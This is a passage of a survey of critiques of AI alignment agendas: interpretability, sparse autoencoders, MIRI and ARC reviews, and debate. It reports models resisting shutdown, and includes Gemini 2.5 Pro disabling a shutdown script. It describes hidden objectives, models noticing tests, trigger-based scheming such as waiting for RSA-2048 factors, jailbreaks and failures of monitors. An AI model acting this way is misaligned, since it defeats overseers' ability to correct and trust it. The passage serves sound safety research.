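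He thought that even a complete list of a model's features would not be enough. A part of the network that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system, or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. He also borrowed the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when auditors inspect it. Similarly, a factory cleaning robot has no plans for a jungle, but it would still do something if placed in one.

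Nanda's list also included predicting what future systems will be like. Segerie replied that interpretability researchers usually explain a phenomenon only after it has been discovered. For example, people first noticed grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, and only then looked inside the network to explain it. He thought reading the latest conference papers would reveal more about future systems.

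His third objection was that interpretability is dual-use, because knowing how models work can also help developers make them more capable. That is easier than making them safe, since capability is easier to measure. Engineers had already sped up models with a method very similar to the logit lens, an interpretability tool that reads a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. If interpretability ever became really useful, he expected researchers would have to keep their findings secret.

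Segerie also worried that interpretability was drawing people away from other work. At the end of one training programme for new safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability. He wanted more of these researchers to work on AI governance, on demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and on keeping models' written reasoning readable.

He later went back over the essay and estimated how likely each claim was to have been right:

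| Claim in 2023 | Segerie's later estimate |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor way to predict future systems | Over 90% |
| Other methods do better at whatever interpretability is for | 30–70%, though still "basically right" for the time being |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70%, because "out of reach" had become a little too strong |
| Successful interpretability would also make models more capable | 10–30% |
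| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% |

He had changed his mind partly because sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected, and partly because simple detectors had caught models trained to misbehave on a secret signal. He also regretted dismissing the value of understanding models better. But he still could not name an interpretability technique that beat more conventional methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

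### Three replies

Richard Ngo objected to starting from a list of uses. He argued that nobody could have said what electricity would be good for before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was enough to recommend it. Segerie answered that the same argument would justify almost any research, so people still have to compare the particular difficulties of each direction.

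Ngo's argument is a good reason to support some research whose uses nobody can foresee, but a weaker reason to choose interpretability over other routes to the same understanding. One participant thought mathematical theories of training would be more direct. The argument is also little help in deciding how many people should work on interpretability, and Ngo himself agreed that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on it.

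Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out that two of Segerie's objections apply to any method of building aligned models. Any such method could also help people build more capable models. And if developers train a model until it satisfies their checks, they partly train it to fool those checks, whether or not the checks look inside the model. Shah suggested that Segerie should have called his essay "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie accepted much of this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on.

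Shah saw interpretability as a way to create new abilities that other safety methods could use. In a debate, for instance, each system might criticise what its opponent was internally "thinking about" as well as what it said. He did not plan backwards from such uses, because he expected it to be very hard to predict what years of research would make possible. But he was keen to try the tools on practical tasks, since researchers who don't understand what is going on will fail at such tasks.

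This reply addresses dual use and models that learn to fool their overseers, but not Segerie's claim that simpler methods work better. Only a comparison of the methods could settle that claim.

In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob later responded to three general objections he drew from Segerie's essay, which he thought was largely good. He tried to answer each objection with a plausible story. He argued that this was enough because a blanket critic claims that interpretability would make no noticeable difference in the vast majority of possible futures.

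The first objection, from cryptography, is that a network has enough capacity to hide a deceptive program so well that nobody could ever find it. Vaintrob agreed, but said that training produces the kind of program a network can learn step by step, and that such programs are unlikely to be as well hidden as they could be. Similarly, no method can verify the behaviour of every possible computer program, yet engineers do verify important pieces of software.

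The second objection is that a full explanation of a network would be impossibly long. Vaintrob replied that engineers can check whether a bridge will stand by treating it as a set of rods and joints. They can ignore the vibrations of the atoms in the steel, because such small-scale details affect the large-scale behaviour only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. If networks are layered in the same way, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and an overseer might have to check only a handful of such behaviours for each word the model writes.

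He was most sympathetic to the third objection, that the research is too slow and AI systems will become dangerous before the tools are ready. He compared the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers had many new ways of probing atoms and didn't know which were fundamental. He did not consider any of his stories more than 50% likely.

Vaintrob succeeds by his own standard, since a story can be plausible even if it is probably false. He refutes the claim that interpretability cannot work, but a critic who only wants fewer people to work on it can accept everything he wrote.

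### Missing benchmarks and the size of the task

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts, Stephen Casper criticized how interpretability researchers measured their progress. He argued that they chose toy problems, showed their best examples and compared interpretability methods only with each other, so nobody could tell whether the tools were any good. An engineer, he wrote, should not grade "different classes of solutions each on different curves". No developer was publicly known to use an interpretability technique in a leading commercial model. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, used a crude filter that blocked images by measuring how similar each one was to a short list of taboo concepts.

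Segerie illustrated the double standard with a paper on ways to make leading chatbots ignore their safety training, which were found without using any explanation of the models' internals. He suspected that people in AI safety would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing by studying those internals.

Hardly anyone in the field now disputes Casper's point. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* and add that researchers have little incentive to change, because journals and conferences accept papers on new methods whether or not anyone can use them. Unlike the other objections to interpretability, Casper's had an obvious remedy, which was to run the comparisons.

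Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to explain such systems by listing their parts. The numbers that make up a leading model can fill a terabyte, so any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out most of what the model does. They preferred a top-down approach, in which researchers look for broad patterns in a network's activity and learn to control them.

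Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had roughly estimated the length of such an explanation in his reply to Segerie. He thought that human concepts might shorten it to a thousandth of the model's size. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would still be at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. He also thought that the explanation would have to account for 90% of what training had achieved, and that the best existing work fell far short. A well-known study of how an image network detects curves explained about half of the relevant performance. He estimated that this half corresponded to well under 10% of the training, because the last improvements in performance require by far the most training.

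Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered that biologists are undaunted by living things, although people did not design them and cannot inspect them nearly as freely as they can a neural network. The comparison is encouraging, but biologists do not have to certify that an animal has no hidden intentions. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a strong case against complete explanations that a person could understand all at once, but a much weaker one against partial explanations. As Vaintrob's bridge example shows, an engineer can be confident about the whole structure without describing most of it.

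### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of the comparisons with simpler methods concern sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers would like each number to stand for one concept, but networks seem to store many more concepts than they have numbers. They do this by representing each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and these directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

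A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that developers train on activations from the model they want to study:

1. It takes a list of activations *x* and computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature in a large dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Most strengths come out as zero.
2. It rebuilds the activations from the features that are left, as *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *c* is a constant.
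3. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what they find, such as "references to bridges". They can also add the feature's direction to the model's activations, which is called steering, to see whether the model starts talking about bridges.

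An autoencoder finds features without anyone specifying them in advance. This appeals to people who worry about unknown dangers, but it also means that the features may not be the ones an overseer needs. Autoencoders also reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Segerie noted that one set of autoencoders for a commercial model captured only about 65% of the variation in its activations, and that a model running on the reconstruction alone would perform very poorly.

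### Comparisons with simple baselines

Interpretability methods are usually compared with a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and fit one weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Probes work well and take seconds to fit, although they provide no explanation.

Many researchers expected autoencoders to improve on probes that can use every activation. Such a probe may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so and therefore work better on unfamiliar texts.

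Nanda's team tested this in early 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised to get round a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from their training data. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on the types of request in its training data but distinctly worse on other types, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

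The team also fitted ordinary probes to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and these did worse on unfamiliar requests too. So the autoencoder had discarded some of the information that the task required, and the restriction to a few features was not the only problem.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on 113 classification datasets under four conditions that might favour them: very few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Because autoencoders might help only occasionally, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. Adding autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options did not reliably improve the results under any of the four conditions. Autoencoders sometimes looked useful for other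 purposes, such as finding mislabelled data, but simple methods could do these things too.

AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), tested ways of steering a model's output. The model had to follow an instruction while including one of 500 concepts, and a language model graded the result from 0 to 2. The score depended on whether the concept appeared, whether the model followed the instruction, and whether the text was fluent. Failing any of these reduced the score to zero. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with autoencoder features stayed below 0.2. Fine-tuning also did far better than autoencoders.

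This result depends partly on how people choose the features. The benchmark picked each feature by its label, which describes the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a concept does not always make the model write about that concept. Dana Arad and colleagues (2025) found that steering worked two to three times better when they first discarded features with little effect on the output. That removes much of the gap with some other methods, but autoencoders still do worse than prompting.

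The comparison with prompting is also unfair in one respect. Prompting works when a model will do what it is asked, and safety researchers are most interested in cases where it won't. The probing results are harder to dismiss, because an overseer who monitors users or models for harmful intent needs that kind of detector, and needs it to work on new attacks.

### Where the tools have helped

In all of these tests the researchers knew what they were looking for, but Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran an exercise in which the auditors did not. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models that grade AI systems during training, including by exploiting their supposed quirks. One invented quirk was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model would add chocolate to recipes but would not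 disclose the reason. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

Three of the teams succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This shows that having access to more than a model's answers can help a great deal. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed, because the teams' data included the suspicious documents that had taught the model its objective. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) notes that some solutions therefore amounted to a fancy search for those documents. The training data of a real misaligned system would probably not include a description of its goals.

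Other successes also involve unexpected findings. Two researchers using autoencoders to study why models make things up came across features that seemed to mark whether the model knew anything about a person or place. By strengthening or weakening these features, they could make the model invent facts about people it didn't know, or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. Researchers at OpenAI examined a model that had learned to cheat on tasks. It looked harmless on their main test of misaligned behaviour, but an autoencoder feature they associated with a "toxic persona" had become more active.

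Some results favour autoencoders even on known tasks. Sieve, a vendor reporting its own results, claimed that autoencoders beat prompting and fine-tuning at controlling a model with instructions of more than 10,000 tokens, with almost no side effects on other requests. In another comparison, which Google DeepMind cites, autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, but did worse when all the text was in English.

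One group of interpretability researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and taught them to chess experts. Segerie called their paper very cool, but he expected general-purpose AI systems to be able to explain such concepts themselves soon.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and use the simplest method that works, whether or not it looks like interpretability. Nanda (2025) makes the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week.

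The Google DeepMind team gave two reasons. First, models now showed behaviour worth studying, such as deception and cheating, but produced it through long chains of written reasoning and the use of outside tools, which existing techniques handle badly. Second, the team was disappointed with its own record. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. In hindsight, it could not say what a lower but still substantial error meant. The team learned far more from practical tasks and doubted that it could have confidently reached its negative verdict without them.

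They therefore propose that every project have a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for a problem with future ones. Researchers can explore freely for a set period, ideally about two weeks, and should then look for a test of what they think they have found. If they cannot find one, they should usually move on.

One of their cases is an experiment in which Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the maths problems it had been assigned and accept shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They did not need to look inside the network to find the confusion or correct it. Another organisation later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with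 this clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

Their main example is a case where looking inside the model did help. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that did not, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features, which had taken years of effort to develop, did no better than this subtraction.

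Google DeepMind acknowledges one doubt about the experiment. The direction that the researchers subtracted might have been mixed up with concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. The team did not think this had happened. If they are right, the experiment comes close to the safety success story that Potts, an optimist about interpretability, had admitted a few months earlier he did not have. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users absurdly, for example, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without analysing the model's internals.

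Google DeepMind classes the Sonnet 4.5 work as a use of model internals rather than as interpretability, because nobody explained how the model recognised tests. The case therefore counts against Segerie's claim that people can always do better without looking inside the model, but it supports the critics who doubted that a detailed explanation was necessary.

The team thanks Casper, Greenblatt, Potts and several others for making these arguments for the approach first and influencing its thinking, and says that Shah was right about many of them well before the team was. The acknowledgements do not name Segerie or Hendrycks. It would be hard to separate the critics' influence from that of the team's own experiments on harmful intent, which had already led it to cut back its work on autoencoders.

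### Whether the field is giving up too much

Hendrycks responded to the announcement by calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of problems in machine learning safety because he doubted it, and he blamed the field's long dominance on a culture of genius worship. The autoencoder results seem to support his early scepticism, but it is easier to predict that a research programme will disappoint than to predict which parts of it will. Steering with internal directions, which is close to the top-down approach he favours, also came partly from the interpretability community.

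Ngo repeated his earlier objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing only projects that seemed likely to produce useful results within ten years. He feared that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements and would forget that anyone had tried to understand intelligence. Another commenter replied that small improvements account for the vast majority of the world's progress, and that many people expect them to reduce the risk from AI substantially.

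David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) uses the history of Venetian glassmaking to comment on the pragmatic turn. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights. The pragmatists agree that some fraction of the field should follow its curiosity, but think researchers already do so more than they should because they enjoy it.

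Google DeepMind also includes a counterexample to its own advice. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, prefers to explore a model until it finds something interesting, and uses objective tests mainly at the end. One of its projects began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is, and continued for a month or two without a clear goal before producing a testable result. Google DeepMind attributes this success to good taste and early access to new models, and warns that most researchers have neither.

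A few days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that two explanations can both fit all of a model's observable behaviour, which makes it hard to identify a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Someone who understands the mechanism can tell the explanations apart, much as a programmer with a debugger can find a fault that is hard to locate from a program's output. He also said that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work by checking how small a circuit is and whether the model still performs the task when they disable everything else.

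Gao and his colleagues had just tried this on small language models that they trained with nearly all connections set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted equally well. This is progress by the standard Gao proposes, and it answers the charge that researchers with ambitious goals cannot tell success from failure. It does not yet answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism, because the models were small, the tasks were simple, and training models this way is far less efficient.

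One critic of the compromise argued that under the pragmatic approach, researchers take on the difficulties of working with a model's internals, but their work is judged against simple methods that don't have those difficulties. As a result, the critic said, only work that does better on the chosen measure survives, and researchers gradually stop asking whether anyone has understood anything. The critic's example was a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the describing model may add inferences that the activations do not contain. An overseer could then get a fluent account of reasoning that never took place in the model, and a good benchmark score would not rule this out.

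That risk is one reason to measure more than performance, as Orgad and colleagues try to do. They call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They judge it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. In their view, new methods should beat prompting and fine-tuning, but an explanation should also identify parts of the network that cause the behaviour, so that changing those parts has the predicted effect without affecting unrelated abilities.

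The field is some way from meeting this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer complain that the work was not actionable enough. Many of the successes that Orgad and colleagues list are also improvements in performance, such as a language model design that drew on research into how networks copy patterns. They count these as benefits, but people who worry about dual use see them as drawbacks. Segerie had by then mostly dropped the dual-use objection, on the grounds that interpretability had done little to make models more capable.

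The same work can also rate differently under the two standards. Orgad and colleagues place Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 in their highest category because it was precise and had been tested. By Gao's standard, the audit achieved much less, because nobody yet knows how the model recognises that it is being tested.

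## Reviews by funders and by an agenda's own researchers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could judge its own agenda with full knowledge of what it had tried and what had failed. Outside critics rarely know this much, but funders can ask for the information before they give money, and people who have worked on an agenda already have it. The longest record of such reviews is about MIRI.

### GiveWell's criticism of MIRI in 2012

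In May 2012 Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that the work might make a catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that the organisation was competent and rejected the argument that a small chance of its being right was enough to justify a donation.

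His best-known objection was that the institute had neglected "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. If developers built advanced AI this way, they might not need to specify its goals perfectly. Developers have since chosen to build agents that act on their own as well, so the distinction between tools and agents offers less protection than it might have.

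Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky published fuller responses later that year.

### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

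Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI's agent foundations agenda in 2016. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers or results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of π is even. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

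Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the first four papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the same papers as outsiders. The last result, logical induction, was still confidential, and only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, heard it presented and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

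The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one thought few computer scientists could have written the paper on self-reasoning. The advisers compared the output as a whole to what a clever but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

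MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the work was good, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, their reaction to the papers is weak evidence of the work's quality. The prediction is a weaker reason to discount the verdict on relevance, which came from people who had spent far longer with MIRI's staff.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding an agenda it doubted:

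- few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, so the verdict might be wrong;
- other funders were unlikely to support it;
- MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001;
- MIRI's senior staff had given a great deal of time to the review and deserved some compensation.

The staff thought they could have defended any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. The grant is therefore weak evidence of whether the reviewers expected the agenda to work.

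### Dewey's odds and MIRI's answer

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. As he understood MIRI's case, people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough, and even small design mistakes could then be catastrophic. On this view, developers need a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason before they build one.

Dewey accepted much of this but doubted that MIRI's mathematics would describe real systems. Theorists already had AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, but he had found no case in which anyone used such a complete description to predict or fix a problem in an actual AI system. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined existing ideas, and that the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better example of theory that engineers had used.

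Dewey gave roughly a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's agenda would significantly help developers build aligned systems if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, above all training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He took that alternative largely from the writing of Christiano, who was also one of the review's advisers. Devising a rival approach does not seem to have made Christiano harsh, since he tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI. The lower estimate depended on how promising the alternative was, and Dewey said that serious problems with learning from people would make him more hopeful about MIRI's work.

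He also counted it against the agenda that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about it, but he gave a reason to distrust this evidence. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, even though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy.

Soares mostly accepted Dewey's summary but said that MIRI was not asking for flawless code. He worried about early choices that look minor and are very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers still deal with the resulting security holes. Dewey asked which failures a given piece of MIRI's theory would prevent. MIRI answered that its research problems did not correspond to particular failures, and that a better general understanding would help with many failures. This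 is a coherent reason to do basic research, but it gives a funder few ways to check progress.

### The larger grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction, which no outsider had reviewed in 2016. Logical induction treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a price, and adjusts these prices so that no trader with limited computing power can exploit them indefinitely.

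The new reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. It had also started funding several other groups, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

Most of its advisers' arguments still left the funder sceptical of MIRI's research. The review had persuaded it only that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. A funder that backs many projects can reasonably pay for such a chance. But one reader's enthusiasm for one result is weak evidence about the agenda, and the advisers had mainly doubted whether such results, however good, would make AI safer.

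### MIRI's later changes of course

MIRI added a machine learning agenda in 2016. In 2017 it began another line of research, which it kept mostly private, to look for foundations for AI that people could understand better than deep learning. In December 2020 it announced that this newer work had largely failed, saying that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. The announcement does not confirm the 2016 verdict, because the reviewers had assessed different work.

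In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and they wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. This reason is closer to that of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who eight years earlier had doubted that MIRI's theory would be useful if deep learning advanced quickly.

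### What ARC is trying to explain

Christiano founded ARC after moving on from amplification and debate. Its theorists want to explain a neural network's behaviour without anyone having to understand the explanation. A program would search for the explanation during training and write it in a new mathematical language for heuristic arguments.

A heuristic argument gives good reason to expect something without proving it. For example, nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but if primes are scattered roughly at random, there should be infinitely many such pairs. ARC conjectures that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation of this kind that is not much longer than a statement of the fact, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. A network's behaviour is also a mathematical fact, so by this principle it should have such an explanation.

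ARC planned to use the explanations in two ways, one of which is mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Developers would first explain why the cameras show the diamond in cases where it is really there. If the cameras later showed it for a different reason, such as tampering, the explanation would no longer fit and the developers would get a warning.

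The other is low probability estimation, which means working out how often a system will do something catastrophic even if it never does so in testing. Hilton (*Low probability estimation*, 2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC's own researchers identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. David Matolcsi worked on ARC's programme from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. In 2025 he published three posts on the obstacles it faced, and ARC recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

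### Matolcsi's counterexamples

The early language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, which is not inside the network. ARC's program would have to treat this as a brute fact about the training data. But if it could also treat "the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to" as a brute fact, it would never expose a model that was only pretending to be nice.

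A program that tried to explain too much would also fail. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. If the program is rewarded for finding the connection, it may use up its computing budget working out the theory of gravity and never reach the facts about deception. Matolcsi considered this the central problem and thought ARC had been putting it off.

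Matolcsi's objection to anomaly detection is that honest behaviour in a new situation also looks anomalous. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots into the vault and the AI guard defeats it with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but nothing in the earlier examples resembled this. ARC hoped to distinguish such cases from tampering by asking what the cameras would show if the guard carried out only some of its planned actions. Partial tampering would make the camera feeds inconsistent, while partial protection would only put the diamond at risk. Matolcsi replied that this test fails if the robber is tampering with the cameras. A guard that defends only half of them also leaves the feeds inconsistent, so the test mistakes honest protection for tampering. ARC had no solution to this case.

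For low probability estimation, he imagined a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in (2/10,000)³ of prompts, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may often be untrue as well. That correlation comes from the people who write prompts, and the model may not contain information about it.

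A scheming model could also wait for a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. The correct factors would have almost no chance of appearing in any realistic set of test prompts, so training the model to lower the estimated risk would hardly affect its plan. In early experiments on small language models, ARC's method also did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that samples more heavily where the rare event is likely and then corrects for the oversampling.

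### The replies, and where the programme stands

One ARC researcher replied that the strongest argument for the work did not depend on either application, because a formal theory of explanation that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something. After more discussion, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

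Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave a bolder answer. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about the data that go into it. ARC would have to derive how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, because that is a matter of computation. It could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is a simple fact about the data. A search biased toward simple facts would not adopt "this model always behaves nicely", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

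This gives ARC a principled place to draw the line, which Matolcsi had said it lacked. It also makes the task harder, as Christiano acknowledged, and the programme easier to refute, because ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward behaviour inside the model as a brute fact.

In 2026 one of ARC's researchers described its current work, which estimates a network's average behaviour without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The researcher's example is estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If someone checked 1,000 of them and found that 600 did, a pollster would estimate 60% overall. ARC's kind of estimator starts at 50% and corrects only for the numbers already checked, so its estimate stays at almost exactly 50%. If the numbers have a hidden pattern, someone has to find it and supply it to the estimator. Under the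 same rule, one cannot conclude from a model's good behaviour in tests that it will behave well elsewhere.

ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks with *random* weights, and has launched a public contest to improve such algorithms. Matolcsi's objections concern trained networks, which contain a lot of structure. The same ARC researcher says the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in that setting, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Anomaly detection is mostly set aside for now, because nobody has been able to state it as a precise conjecture. The researcher's view of that application is now close to Matolcsi's.

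### The debate safety case as a self-review

Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch for debate is closer to an audit that an agenda's supporters carried out on themselves. Irving, who co-invented debate, was one of them. Later work has supported some of the assumptions behind their imagined AI research agent much better than others:

| What must hold | Support by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training produces debaters that play well and do not avoid winning moves | No known way to rule out such avoidance; training in one experiment improved answers but also taught debaters to exploit the judge |
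| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A theorem, corrected in 2026, that holds on average over many questions and lets an honest debater win only with a stable argument |
| People judge the simplest claims correctly | The theorem assumes this; experiments give mixed results |
| Errors stay rare after deployment because training continues | A theoretical argument; the debate experiments described earlier judged answers to set questions, not an agent at work |
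| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Depends on how a company uses the agent |
| The system is not extremely superhuman | Reasonable for current systems, with no agreed point at which it stops being true |

Only the second row is supported by a proof, and that proof depends on the third row. Outside critics had concentrated on these two rows, asking whether honest debaters can win and whether people judge well. Buhl and colleagues had to connect the debate game to an actual deployment, which raised the issues of exploration hacking and the limit to low-stakes uses.

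### What access adds and how it can mislead

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC, could report things that readers of its papers would not know. Researchers there often put off hard questions, promising to return to them once ARC had dealt with brute facts. Most of the theoretical work in his last six months there assumed that developers already had a slow but reliable detector of catastrophes. His colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success.

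Even so, after more than a year there he could not describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano. Critics such as Soares, who relied only on published posts and a few conversations, were therefore likely to misdescribe some agendas even if they were careful.

Insiders' estimates are also linked to their career decisions. Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, and admitted that with the stakes so high, any larger number would have obliged him to keep working at ARC. Christiano, explaining why he was passing up other work to lead ARC, put it at about 10%. People tend to stay in a programme if they believe in it and leave if they don't, so neither current nor former staff are a fair sample of informed opinion. Christiano also thought that if ARC failed, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would provide evidence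 that does not depend on anyone's career.

Funders have to compare agendas, which critics of a single agenda seldom do. But funders depend on experts who are often committed to rival approaches, and they favour work whose quality those experts can recognise quickly. Funders may also be close to the people they review. Open Philanthropy counted shared values in MIRI's favour, and MIRI's staff read the account of the 2016 grant before publication.

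Researchers who review their own agenda know where the gaps are, but they have a reason to describe each gap as a task for future research. Buhl and colleagues, for example, proposed more work on exploration hacking. An independent reviewer with the same facts might have asked how long people should keep looking for a solution before giving up on the agenda.

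## Surveys of the whole field

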